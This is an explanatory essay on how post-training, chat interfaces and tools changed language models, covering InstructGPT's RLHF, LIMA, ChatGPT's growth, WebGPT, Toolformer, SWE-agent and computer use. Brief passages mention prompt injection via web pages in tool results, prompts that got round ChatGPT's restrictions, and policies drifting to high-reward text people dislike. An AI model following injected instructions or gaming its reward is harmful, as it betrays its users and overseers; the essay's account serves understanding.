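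The first step was ordinary supervised instruction tuning. The contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations.

For the second step, the tuned model wrote between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and a response and produces a single number. Its training minimises this loss:

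loss = −(1 / (K choose 2)) × E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the response the contractor preferred, y_l is the other response, and r is the reward model's score. K is the number of responses ranked, so K choose 2 is the number of pairs (36 for nine responses), and E is an average over the data. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its capabilities index. It converts a gap in scores into the probability that a person will prefer the first response. If the two scores are equal, that probability is 50% and the loss for the pair is 0.69. If the preferred response scores two points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards the right order. The finished reward model predicted contractors' choices about 72% of the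 time, roughly as often as the contractors agreed with one another.

The third step is the reinforcement learning. The model writes a response to one of about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to be maximised is:

objective = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π_RL(text) ]

The first term is the reward. In the second, π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to its response, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the model from the first step gives to the same response. The second term penalises the model in training for diverging from the first-step model. If a response is 100 tokens long and the model in training makes every token twice as likely as the first-step model does, then with OpenAI's β of 0.02 the penalty is 0.02 × 100 × log 2, or about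 1.4 points of reward.

The penalty is necessary because the reward model only approximates the contractors' preferences, which it learned from a limited set of responses. A model that moves too far from those responses may produce text that scores well but that no person would like. In OpenAI's tests, the model did badly both with no penalty and with a penalty a hundred times larger than the one OpenAI used. OpenAI added the third term, which rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary pretraining text, after scores on some benchmarks fell.

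These steps took far less computation than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each being the work done in a day by a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second. Tuning on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, or 0.13% as much, and the reinforcement learning took 60, or 1.6%.

### What improved and what did not

Contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. InstructGPT also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% versus 41%) on tasks such as summarising, where the response should contain only information from the prompt. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, and InstructGPT was also preferred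 on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3.

Some of this gain was available without any training. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before a request so that GPT-3 would treat it as an instruction. InstructGPT's win rate fell from 85% against plain GPT-3 to 71% against GPT-3 with the best prefix they found. On the reward model's S-shaped curve, those rates correspond to gaps of 1.7 and 0.9 points, so by this rough measure two hours of prompt writing closed about half the gap.

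In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) expressed the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase pretraining compute to get the same improvement without the new technique. For InstructGPT, they estimated a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions, more than 130 on some other language benchmarks, and no gain on many. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a factor of 3,900 represents about six years of growth. They worked from other people's published results and have little confidence in any single estimate. The 3,900 figure is also large partly because making a model bigger does little to make it follow instructions.

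On standard benchmarks the picture is very different. These are zero-shot scores from Ouyang and colleagues:

| Test | GPT-3, 175 billion | InstructGPT, 175 billion | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a continuation (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 80.7 | 55.2 |
| French to English translation (BLEU score) | 38.9 | 34.3 | 25.8 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 64.3 | 59.9 | 45.5 |
| Reading with reasoning over the text (DROP) | 27.5 | 15.2 | 14.7 |

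The small model whose responses people preferred scored much lower than GPT-3 on all four tests. It had less knowledge and weaker reading comprehension, but it followed instructions. Even the full-size InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on three of the four tests. Without the pretraining text in the third step, the declines were larger, and the translation score fell to 24.2.

Most of these losses shrink when the prompt includes worked examples. GPT-3 and InstructGPT then score 69.8 and 69.9 on SQuADv2, and 35.3 and 33.3 on DROP. A gap of about three points remains on translation. So tuning changed what the model did by default much more than what it could do. Its default behavior became better on customers' requests and worse on some academic tests.

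OpenAI released an early version of InstructGPT to customers in January 2021, trained only on demonstrations, and made the InstructGPT models its default a year later. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced the switch and notes that the models had been in beta for more than a year. Most people first encountered a model trained this way in ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

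### Why prediction error did not show the gain

The scaling law has no term for post-training. A deeper problem is that training a model to follow instructions can make it worse at predicting text.

Suppose that on the web, a request like the serendipity prompt is followed by an answer 30% of the time and by another exercise 70% of the time. A perfect base model gives exactly those probabilities, and its average error at that point is 0.61. Tuning raises the probability of an answer to 99%. The model is now more than three times as likely to do what the user wants, but its error on web text at that point rises to 3.23, because it gives another exercise a probability of only 1%. In a document of 500 tokens, this change, the one that matters most to the user, would raise the average error by only about 0.005, a sixth of the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla.

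Measuring error on good responses instead of web text doesn't solve the problem. When OpenAI tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, the error on held-back demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the data, which would normally be a reason to stop. OpenAI trained for 16 passes anyway, because the reward model's scores and human ratings both kept improving. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) saw the same thing with a different model and had to choose the best version by reading its responses to 50 prompts. A likely reason is that a request has many good responses and the test contains only one. As a model settles on its own way of answering, it gives the test response's wording a lower probability, even if its own answer is better.

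### The superficial alignment hypothesis

OpenAI wrote that the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. It reasoned that the training could teach the model only a limited amount because the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. The small amount of training is some evidence for this view, but brief training on well-chosen material might still teach a lot.

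Zhou and colleagues made the idea testable with their "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough. They used 1,000, while instruction-tuning collections, including the one for Flan-PaLM, had grown to millions. They took 750 examples from sources such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and drew the other 50 from an existing instruction dataset, keeping the prompts varied and the style of the responses uniform. They used these examples to tune LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, without reinforcement learning.

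Raters compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's response as good or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, then the leading model, and 65% of the time against a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples.

The 1,000 examples contained no dialogues, but LIMA could still hold a conversation, though not well. It failed on 15 of 42 turns. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues to the training data, hardly enough to teach a model to converse from scratch. After that, LIMA failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%.

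The 43% in the comparison with GPT-4 includes ties, so LIMA won less often than that, and raters preferred GPT-4 in the other 57%. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that LIMA was less robust than commercial products and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt often produced a weak response. Reliability is a large part of how capable a deployed model is, so training on a thousand examples did not reproduce everything that commercial post-training achieved.

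*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that experiments of this kind show that superficial methods can achieve some alignment. They do not establish that everything tuning adds is superficial.

The main experimental reply, *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), tested models on tasks with right and wrong answers, such as mathematics and multi-step reasoning. Style and format stopped improving after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. But accuracy kept rising with more examples, following a power law, in which each tenfold increase in data multiplies performance by the same factor. Most of the rise came from better reasoning. Zhou and colleagues had found no improvement when they increased the data up to sixteenfold, but they used a 7-billion-parameter model and had another AI model grade how helpful its answers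 were. Such grading may be more sensitive to style than to mistakes in reasoning.

The kind of jump instruction tuning produced depends on which side of this disagreement is right. If tuning only teaches format, it gives a level jump, because there is soon little format left to learn. If it also keeps improving reasoning as developers add data, it can produce a slope change. The evidence from 2021 and 2022 mostly fits a level jump, because the gains were largest in usability and in zero-shot scores that few-shot prompts could already match. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between base and tuned models lies in a narrow set of stylistic words, but finds that reasoning may be less superficial. This dispute grew once developers began training for reasoning directly.

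Researchers also disagree about teaching models new knowledge in post-training. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* reports that post-training can help a model take in facts newer than its pretraining data. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), summarising other studies, concludes that forcing new knowledge into a model at this stage makes it hallucinate more.

An experiment in Yang's *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026) suggests that the amount and variety of text matter more than the training stage. Yang tried to teach a model with 8 billion parameters the contents of 265 obscure articles and books, about 1.3 million tokens. Continuing to pretrain the model on the originals made it worse at answering questions about them. Yang then had GPT-4 write 455 million tokens of varied discussion of the same material, and training on that raised the score from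 39.5% to 56.2%. After ordinary instruction tuning, the model could summarise one of the articles when given only its title and author. The model gained the knowledge by predicting about 600 times as much text as LIMA's whole training set contains, and instruction tuning then let people ask for it.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that "knowledge" and "capabilities" had never been defined precisely, so supporters were making at least three separate arguments: that it is enough to have a few examples, to change a few parameters, or to write a good prompt. It proposes a definition from algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Roughly, a base model already has an ability if a short program is enough to get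 good performance out of it. But a short program can still be hard to find. LIMA's thousand examples amount to a few books' worth of text, but GPT-3's first customers had no such set, so the ability was of no practical use to them.

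## 2022–2023: The chat interface

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free web page where anyone could type a message and respond to the reply. Until then the company had sold its language models mainly to programmers, who used them through an API, which lets one program send requests to another.

### How OpenAI made ChatGPT

ChatGPT started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, an updated version of GPT-3. According to AIwire (2022), OpenAI had trained the series on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021 and hadn't announced it before ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI (2022) wrote in its launch announcement that that model finished training in early 2022, well before the release.

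OpenAI then followed the same RLHF steps as for InstructGPT, but with dialogue. Human trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could consult suggestions from a model. OpenAI converted InstructGPT's training data into dialogue format and mixed it with these new conversations. For the reward model, trainers ranked alternative versions of randomly selected replies from their conversations with the chatbot, judging each one in context.

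The model retains nothing between messages. Chat software gives it a memory by sending the earlier conversation with each new message, up to a maximum length, so the model continues a growing transcript. A programmer could have built the same software on GPT-3. Training on dialogue makes the model better at using the transcript, for example to work out what "make it shorter" refers to. Such training may need little data, since training on 30 dialogues removed most of LIMA's failures in conversation.

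The trainers' tastes also affected how ChatGPT wrote. It often began replies by saying it was a language model trained by OpenAI. Nobody had deliberately added that phrase, but the trainers ranked it highly. They also preferred longer answers, which made the model wordy. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes gave false answers that sounded plausible, and said this was hard to fix partly because reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against.

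### How close it was to earlier models

In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), four of the people who built ChatGPT described it as a small technical step. Liam Fedus, a scientist at OpenAI, said the team had started from the same language model as InstructGPT, added conversational data and adjusted the training a little. (OpenAI had by then used the InstructGPT method on GPT-3.5 as well as GPT-3.) Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year and that ChatGPT was "not a fundamentally more capable model than what we had previously." John Schulman, a co-founder, said scores on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially between the models.

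Companies usually exaggerate how new their products are, so these statements are fairly credible. But OpenAI had one reason to stress ChatGPT's similarity to GPT-3.5. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, said the team had felt comfortable releasing ChatGPT partly because GPT-3.5 was already in public use.

Outside tests mostly support them. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, traced the family from OpenAI's documentation. The base model was code-davinci-002. Supervised instruction tuning turned it into text-davinci-002, RLHF produced text-davinci-003, and further work on chat produced gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI later sold through the API. Scores for all of them appear in a table compiled by Fu, Ou and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Hub*:

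| Model | Latest training | MMLU (exam questions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | Pretraining | 64.5 | 66.6 | 73.7 | 47.0 |
| text-davinci-002 | Instruction tuning | 60.0 | 55.4 | 67.2 | – |
| text-davinci-003 | RLHF | 64.6 | – | 70.7 | – |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | RLHF, for chat | 67.3 | 74.9 | 70.1 | 48.1 |
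| GPT-4 | RLHF | 86.4 | 92.0 | – | 67.0 |

Compared with its base model, the chat model gained about three points on MMLU and one on HumanEval, and lost nearly four on BIG-Bench Hard. Differences this small mean little, because the table combines the researchers' own tests with results from other papers. The clearest gain was eight points in school mathematics. The tests used prompts with worked examples, so they measure something close to latent ability.

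Ye and colleagues compared the models on 21 datasets covering nine kinds of language task. The chat model did about as well as text-davinci-003 on most tasks and worse on three, including reading comprehension. With three examples in the prompt, the base model scored higher than the chat model at judging opinions in laptop reviews, 97% to 91%, though the researchers tested the base model on only 100 samples.

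### The jump in use

ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its launch. GPT-3 had taken two years to gain a million subscribed users, an average of about 10,000 a week, according to Thompson (2022), in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*. Before ChatGPT's launch, some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a press account quoted by Willison (2023).

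The Verge (2024) reports that Fedus remembered about 10% of the testers in the private test using ChatGPT every day, and two of them, both company founders, talking to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. The team only later saw this as a sign of lasting appeal. Fedus told Heaven that earlier attempts at general-purpose chatbots had made him think ChatGPT was unlikely to succeed.

The investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 57 million users by the end of December and 100 million monthly users in January. UBS considered this the fastest growth of any consumer application in history (Hu, 2023, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*). TikTok had taken about nine months to reach 100 million users and Instagram two and a half years, according to the technology policy institute ITIF (2023). The UBS figures are outside estimates based partly on web traffic, but the growth would be exceptionally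 fast even if they were far off.

Growth was most sudden in the first two months and then slowed. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users for 2023 and more than 800 million for October 2025, according to Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion for September 2026. These weekly counts are stricter than the earlier monthly ones, so the two aren't directly comparable. The weekly count grew eightfold in about two years and then by about half in the next year.

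Use therefore jumped, but ability as measured by benchmarks did not. Users may still have gained more than easier access. Suppose a model's first reply meets the user's need 60% of the time, and each follow-up message fixes half of the remaining failures. A user who can reply twice succeeds 90% of the time, but a benchmark that scores only the first reply still records 60%. Schulman similarly said that ChatGPT inferred what users meant more readily and let them get what they wanted by going back and forth. Deployed capability rose, but no standard test at the time measured by how much.

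It is also unclear which of the changes drew people in, because the free price, the web page and the dialogue training arrived together and nobody ran an experiment to separate their effects. Fedus thought the conversational data had helped a great deal, while Leike said the team didn't understand what was driving the popularity. Instruction tuning alone was not enough, because OpenAI had already offered instruction-tuned models on its API for most of 2022 without anything like this response.

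### GPT-4 as a test case

GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 19 points higher than the chat model on both MMLU and HumanEval and 17 points higher in school mathematics, but people used it through the same kind of chat window. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, which Fu and colleagues quote, that the difference from GPT-3.5 could be "subtle" in casual conversation and appeared only in sufficiently complex tasks. In GPT-4's technical report, raters preferred its responses to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of about 5,200 prompts. InstructGPT, by contrast, had won 85% of comparisons with GPT-3 while losing ground on several benchmarks. The comparison is rough because the raters and prompts were different, but it suggests that preference and benchmark scores measured largely separate things.

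The technical report also shows how much of GPT-4's ability OpenAI could forecast. To predict the final error, OpenAI trained smaller models by the same method and fitted this curve:

L(C) = aC^b + c

This is a simpler version of the 2022 scaling law. Training compute, C, replaces the separate terms for model size and data. The error that can't be removed is c, and a and b are constants, with b negative. The smaller runs used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results, and GPT-4's final error was very close to the prediction.

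OpenAI also predicted success on problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises that a computer marks by running the code. For this it used runs with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and assumed that:

average of −log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, and α and k are constants. Suppose a small model's average on the left-hand side is 3.0, which corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) pass rate of 5%, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies that average by 0.55. Three tenfold increases then raise the pass rate to 19%, 40% and 61%. Testers can predict a large improvement in this way if the small models succeed occasionally and are given enough attempts to measure how often.

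OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the group it charted and almost as accurate for the rest, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. OpenAI acknowledged in the report that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one task, judging whether a bet was wise given what the gambler knew, larger earlier models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 got nearly every question right.

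A forecasting method that works for programming tests may not work for other tests. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability that a model gives to the wrong options. A model that gives the right option a probability of 35% answers correctly if the three wrong options have 25%, 20% and 20%, but incorrectly if they have 45%, 10% and 10%. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probability of every option, not just the right one, will change with scale.

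The technical report also compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF on multiple-choice questions from a range of exams. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, and OpenAI concluded that the exam results came mainly from pretraining. This is good evidence about knowledge and short-answer reasoning, but the format hides much of what RLHF changes. A model that only has to pick a letter can't ramble or give the wrong kind of answer. Before RLHF, GPT-4's confidence in its answers closely matched how often they were right, but the match was much worse afterwards.

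OpenAI's forecasts extrapolated a trend in compute while the training method stayed the same. They helped predict how capable GPT-4 would be, but no one could have used them to predict the demand for ChatGPT.

### How an interface can affect later models

A popular interface can still indirectly make later models more capable, by giving developers data, money and a reason to compete. GPT-4 benefited little from this, since OpenAI finished pretraining it in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT launched.

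There is direct evidence that usage data reaches training. OpenAI launched ChatGPT partly to collect feedback and let users flag bad responses. Agarwal told Heaven that when the team found prompts that got round the model's restrictions, it added them to the training and testing data, and that all the data it was seeing fed into a future model. OpenAI says in its GPT-5 announcement that it continuously trains the router, which chooses the model that handles each request, on signals such as when users switch models and which responses they prefer. The announcement also highlights improvements in writing, coding and health, three of ChatGPT's most common uses. OpenAI can study such uses in detail, and analysed 1.5 million conversations in a paper with the economist David Deming. None of this measures how much more capable the data made any model. A better router sends requests to the right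 model without improving the models themselves, and users' preferences are a poor guide to whether a difficult answer is correct.

Within about three months of the launch, OpenAI had also signed a multibillion-dollar deal with Microsoft and was testing a $20-a-month subscription. In 2026 OpenAI reported more than 50 million subscribers, which at that price would bring in about $12 billion a year. Business customers supplied just over 40% of its revenue and were catching up with consumers. Revenue on this scale pays for computing power and researchers, which help to build better models. It is harder to say how much of the investment would have come without ChatGPT, because Microsoft had been funding OpenAI since 2019.

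Other developers responded within months. Heaven described a gold rush of companies and investors, and by May 2023 Fu and colleagues listed Alpaca, Vicuna, Koala and Dolly, four chatbots made by tuning openly available base models. Fu and colleagues thought it was relatively easy to make a chatbot that resembled GPT-3.5 in small talk, and saw complex reasoning as the real difference between strong and weak models. The first wave of imitation therefore spread the chat format more than it advanced ability. Competition continued in later years. OpenAI passed a billion active users in 2026, later than it had reportedly expected, and CTV News cites stronger competition.

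Programmers also used OpenAI's models more. According to Willison's notes, OpenAI's API processed 200 million tokens a minute in 2023 and 6 billion a minute in October 2025, a thirtyfold increase. This growth gave AI developers a large market for models that could do more than chat. Better models and lower prices also drove the growth, so the figures can't show how much of it came from the chat interface.

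## 2021–2024: Tools and agents

A language model on its own only produces text. It can draft an email but can't send it, and it can't report today's weather, because its training data ended months earlier. Between 2021 and 2024, developers got round these limits by connecting models to search engines, calculators, programming environments and eventually whole computers.

### One tool call from start to finish

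OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) gives the example of a user who asks what the weather is like in Boston. The developer's software sends the model the question and a description of a function called get_current_weather, which takes a location and a unit of temperature. The model first writes a short structured request that names the function and fills in "Boston" and "fahrenheit". The software reads the request, looks up the weather and adds the result, say 72 degrees and sunny, to the transcript. It then runs the model again on the longer transcript, and the model answers the user in an ordinary sentence.

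As Willison (2023) explains, the developer's code, not the model, runs the tool and passes back the result. The developer can therefore limit what a tool does, for instance by asking the user to confirm before an email goes out. But the result enters the same transcript as the user's instructions, so if a web page contains instructions, the model may follow them.

If the software repeats this loop, and the model chooses each call in light of earlier results, the system is called an agent.

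A developer can give a model tools in two ways. The first is to use only the scaffold, by describing the tools in the prompt and writing the software that runs them. The model's parameters stay the same, so any improvement comes from latent ability. The second is to train the model on examples of tool use, which may teach it something new. Most products combine the two, so it is often hard to tell how much each contributed.

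### Training models to use a browser and a calculator

OpenAI trained a model to browse the web a year before it released ChatGPT. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) started from GPT-3 and built a text-only browser for it. At each step, the model receives a summary that includes the question and the text of the current page. It then writes one command, such as a command to search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. The software carries out the command and produces the next summary. When the browsing ends, the model writes an answer based on the passages it quoted.

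GPT-3 could not use this browser without further training, because it had not learned the format of the commands. OpenAI collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the browser and trained the model to imitate them. People also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and OpenAI used most of these comparisons to train a reward model. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one the reward model scored highest.

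Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Raters preferred the system's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For the best earlier system, which used much less computation, the figure against the Reddit answers was 23%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of the system's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. GPT-3 did worse on both measures at every size tested.

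The browser accounts for only part of this improvement. In 68% of comparisons, raters preferred the system that chose among 64 answers over one trained only on the demonstrations, so the reward model and the extra inference compute also mattered.

WebGPT needed people to show it how to use its tool. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, found a way to do without most of that work. They used GPT-J, an openly available model with 6.7 billion parameters, and five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search engine and a separate question-answering model. After seeing a few examples, GPT-J inserted possible tool calls into ordinary web text. Software ran each call, and the researchers kept it only if it made the following text easier to predict:

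error without the result − error with the result ≥ threshold

For example, in the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test," the model might give "29%" a probability of 5% without help, but 60% after a calculator has divided 400 by 1,400 and returned 0.29. The error at that point falls from 3.0 to 0.5, so the call is useful. (The real calculation averages over the next few tokens and gives the nearest ones more weight.) The researchers then trained GPT-J on the text with the useful calls left in. They still trained it to predict text, but the text now included examples of when a tool helps.

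Because Schick and colleagues also tested the trained model with its tools switched off, their results separate the effect of the training from the effect of the tools:

| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer, tools on | GPT-3, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (ASDiv) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| Completing factual statements (T-REx) | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
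| General questions (WebQS) | 18.5 | 18.9 | 26.3 | 29.0 |
| Questions about dates (Dateset) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |

Most of Toolformer's gain came from using tools. Training alone nearly doubled its mathematics score, perhaps because the model had seen so many worked calculations, but did little for its scores on factual tests. Some of the added ability came from other systems. On T-REx, one of the factual tests, Toolformer nearly always used the question-answering model, which is itself a trained neural network.

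Most models with fewer than about 775 million parameters gained little or nothing from tools because they had not learned to use them well. Toolformer also could not pass one tool's output to another or refine a poor search, so it was not yet an agent.

### Tools in ChatGPT

ChatGPT could not browse the web when it launched. In March 2023, 15 months after WebGPT, OpenAI began a limited release of the add-ons described in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023). They included a browser, a tool for running Python code, and services from companies such as Expedia. For the outside companies' services, OpenAI used the scaffold method, putting each plugin's documentation into the model's prompt.

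In June 2023 OpenAI released versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that it had trained to recognise when a function was needed and to write a correctly formatted request. According to *OpenAI introduces function calling for GPT-4*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the earlier versions could already do this to some extent but sometimes tried to use tools they did not have. OpenAI reported a significant improvement in GPT-4's function calling but gave no before-and-after score. Even a small improvement would matter for agents, because errors compound over a series of calls as they do over the tokens of a long answer.

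The effect of running code is easier to measure. OpenAI made the Python interpreter available to ChatGPT subscribers in July 2023 (Datanami, *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Code Interpreter, ‘Your Personal Data Analyst’*, 2023). Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested it on MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions, in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter* (2023). GPT-4 had scored 42.2%, and the version with the interpreter scored 69.7%. The score reached 84.3% when the researchers also told the model to check its answers with code and took a weighted vote over several attempts.

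The first comparison may also reflect other changes OpenAI made to the model, so Zhou and colleagues also varied how much code the same model could use. Allowing one block of code instead of none raised accuracy by 6.9 points. Accuracy rose further when the model could run code any number of times, because it could detect an error or an implausible result and try again.

By mid-2024 the best models scored over 90% on the once-difficult MATH benchmark, and better post-training had raised GPT-4's score from about 50% to 72%.

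### Changing only the scaffold

Software engineering is the cleanest test of what a scaffold can do on its own. SWE-bench contains 2,294 real problems from 12 popular Python packages. A system receives a description of a problem and must change the package's code so that a set of tests passes. In early attempts, software picked out the files that seemed most relevant, and the model had to write the whole fix in one go. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of the problems this way.

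*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024) raised this to 12.47% without any training. Its scaffold lets the model search the code, open files, edit them and run programs over many turns. The file viewer shows 100 lines at a time. A search that finds more than 50 matches returns a request for a more specific query, and the editor rejects changes that contain certain errors and reports the error. The scaffold shortens the output of each older step to a single line to save space in the transcript.

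The researchers used a subset of 300 problems to find out which parts mattered:

| Setup for GPT-4 Turbo | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, with relevant files supplied | 2.7% |
| Agent with an ordinary command line | 11.0% |
| SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| SWE-agent without its editing command | 10.3% |
| SWE-agent showing whole files | 12.7% |
| SWE-agent with search results shown one by one | 12.0% |

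A little over half of the gain came from letting the model act repeatedly on a real computer, and the rest came from the design of the interface. Showing search results one by one, as programs for people often do, worked worse than having no special search command at all (15.7%). The model tended to go through every match until it used up its budget or its context window.

The scaffold raised the average cost of a solved problem on this subset from $0.13 to $1.67. The gain also depended on the model. Claude 3 Opus rose from 3.8% to 10.5% on the full benchmark with the same scaffold, but several other models did poorly with it, and some could not handle a long enough transcript. SWE-agent would probably have helped GPT-3 little, much as instruction tuning had not helped small models.

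### Training a model to use ordinary software

SWE-agent adapted the tools to suit the model. In October 2024 Anthropic instead trained its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to use software made for people. The model receives a screenshot, works out how many pixels to move the cursor, and outputs a command to click or type. A developer's program carries out the command and returns a new screenshot.

Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* reports that training the model to count pixels accurately was critical. Anthropic trained it on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and was surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other programs. The company said computer use mainly makes it easier for AI systems to apply the cognitive skills they already have.

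The model still did much worse than people. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, it scored 14.9% from screenshots alone and 22.0% when it could take more steps, according to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). People generally score 70% to 75%. The next-best system scored 7.8%, but it was a competitor's system rather than an earlier Claude, so the difference does not measure the effect of the training.

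The release was also better at software engineering than the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for the same price and at the same speed. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of problems that people had checked, rose from 33.4% to 49.0%. Anthropic did not say how much of this improvement came from training on tool use.

Computer use improved quickly after that, as developers began training models with reinforcement learning on long tasks that involve tools. By early 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.5% on OSWorld and GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%, against a human baseline of about 72.4%, according to figures compiled by the blog VibeCodeHQ. Reaching human level on this test means less than it may seem to, because Epoch AI found the tasks realistic but mostly simple. Most take fewer than ten clicks, text entries or keyboard commands.

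### Measuring the gains in training compute

A rise of 27 points on MATH and a rise of 11 points on SWE-bench are hard to compare. Compute-equivalent gain, which gave the figure of 3,900 for InstructGPT, puts such improvements on one scale. Davidson and colleagues define it in four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
2. Measure the score of the same model with the new technique.
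3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The third step would ideally involve training a series of larger models. Davidson and colleagues instead searched published results for a small model that used the technique and beat a larger model that did not. The ratio of the two models' training compute is then a lower bound on the gain. For Toolformer, they estimated that GPT-J took 1.5 × 10^22 operations to train and GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23:

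3.1 × 10^23 / 1.5 × 10^22 ≈ 20.7

Toolformer beat GPT-3 on arithmetic, factual statements and dates, so its estimated gain there is more than 20. On general questions it beat only OPT, a model with about seven times GPT-J's training compute, which gives a gain of more than 7. On questions in other languages, it showed no significant gain despite having a translator.

Most of the techniques they examined were worth more than 5 times the training compute, and many were worth more than 20. If training compute grows fourfold a year, those factors represent about 14 and 26 months of growth. The training that the techniques required typically cost less than 1% of pretraining, though some made each answer much more expensive:

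| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on its best tests | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT's browser training | Over 13 on one test | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting for a chain of thought | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Agent that searches over possible steps (LATS) | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 times |
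| Choosing among 100 solutions with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |

These numbers are easy to misread. A calculator can improve a model's arithmetic as much as 20 times the pretraining compute would, but it doesn't help with translation, whereas more pretraining tends to help with almost everything. Researchers may also report the tests on which their technique looks best. Some of the larger models used for comparison were trained on too little text for their size, which weakened them and inflated the gains. Davidson and colleagues also warn that Toolformer and GPT-3 come from different model families, so tools are not the only difference between them.

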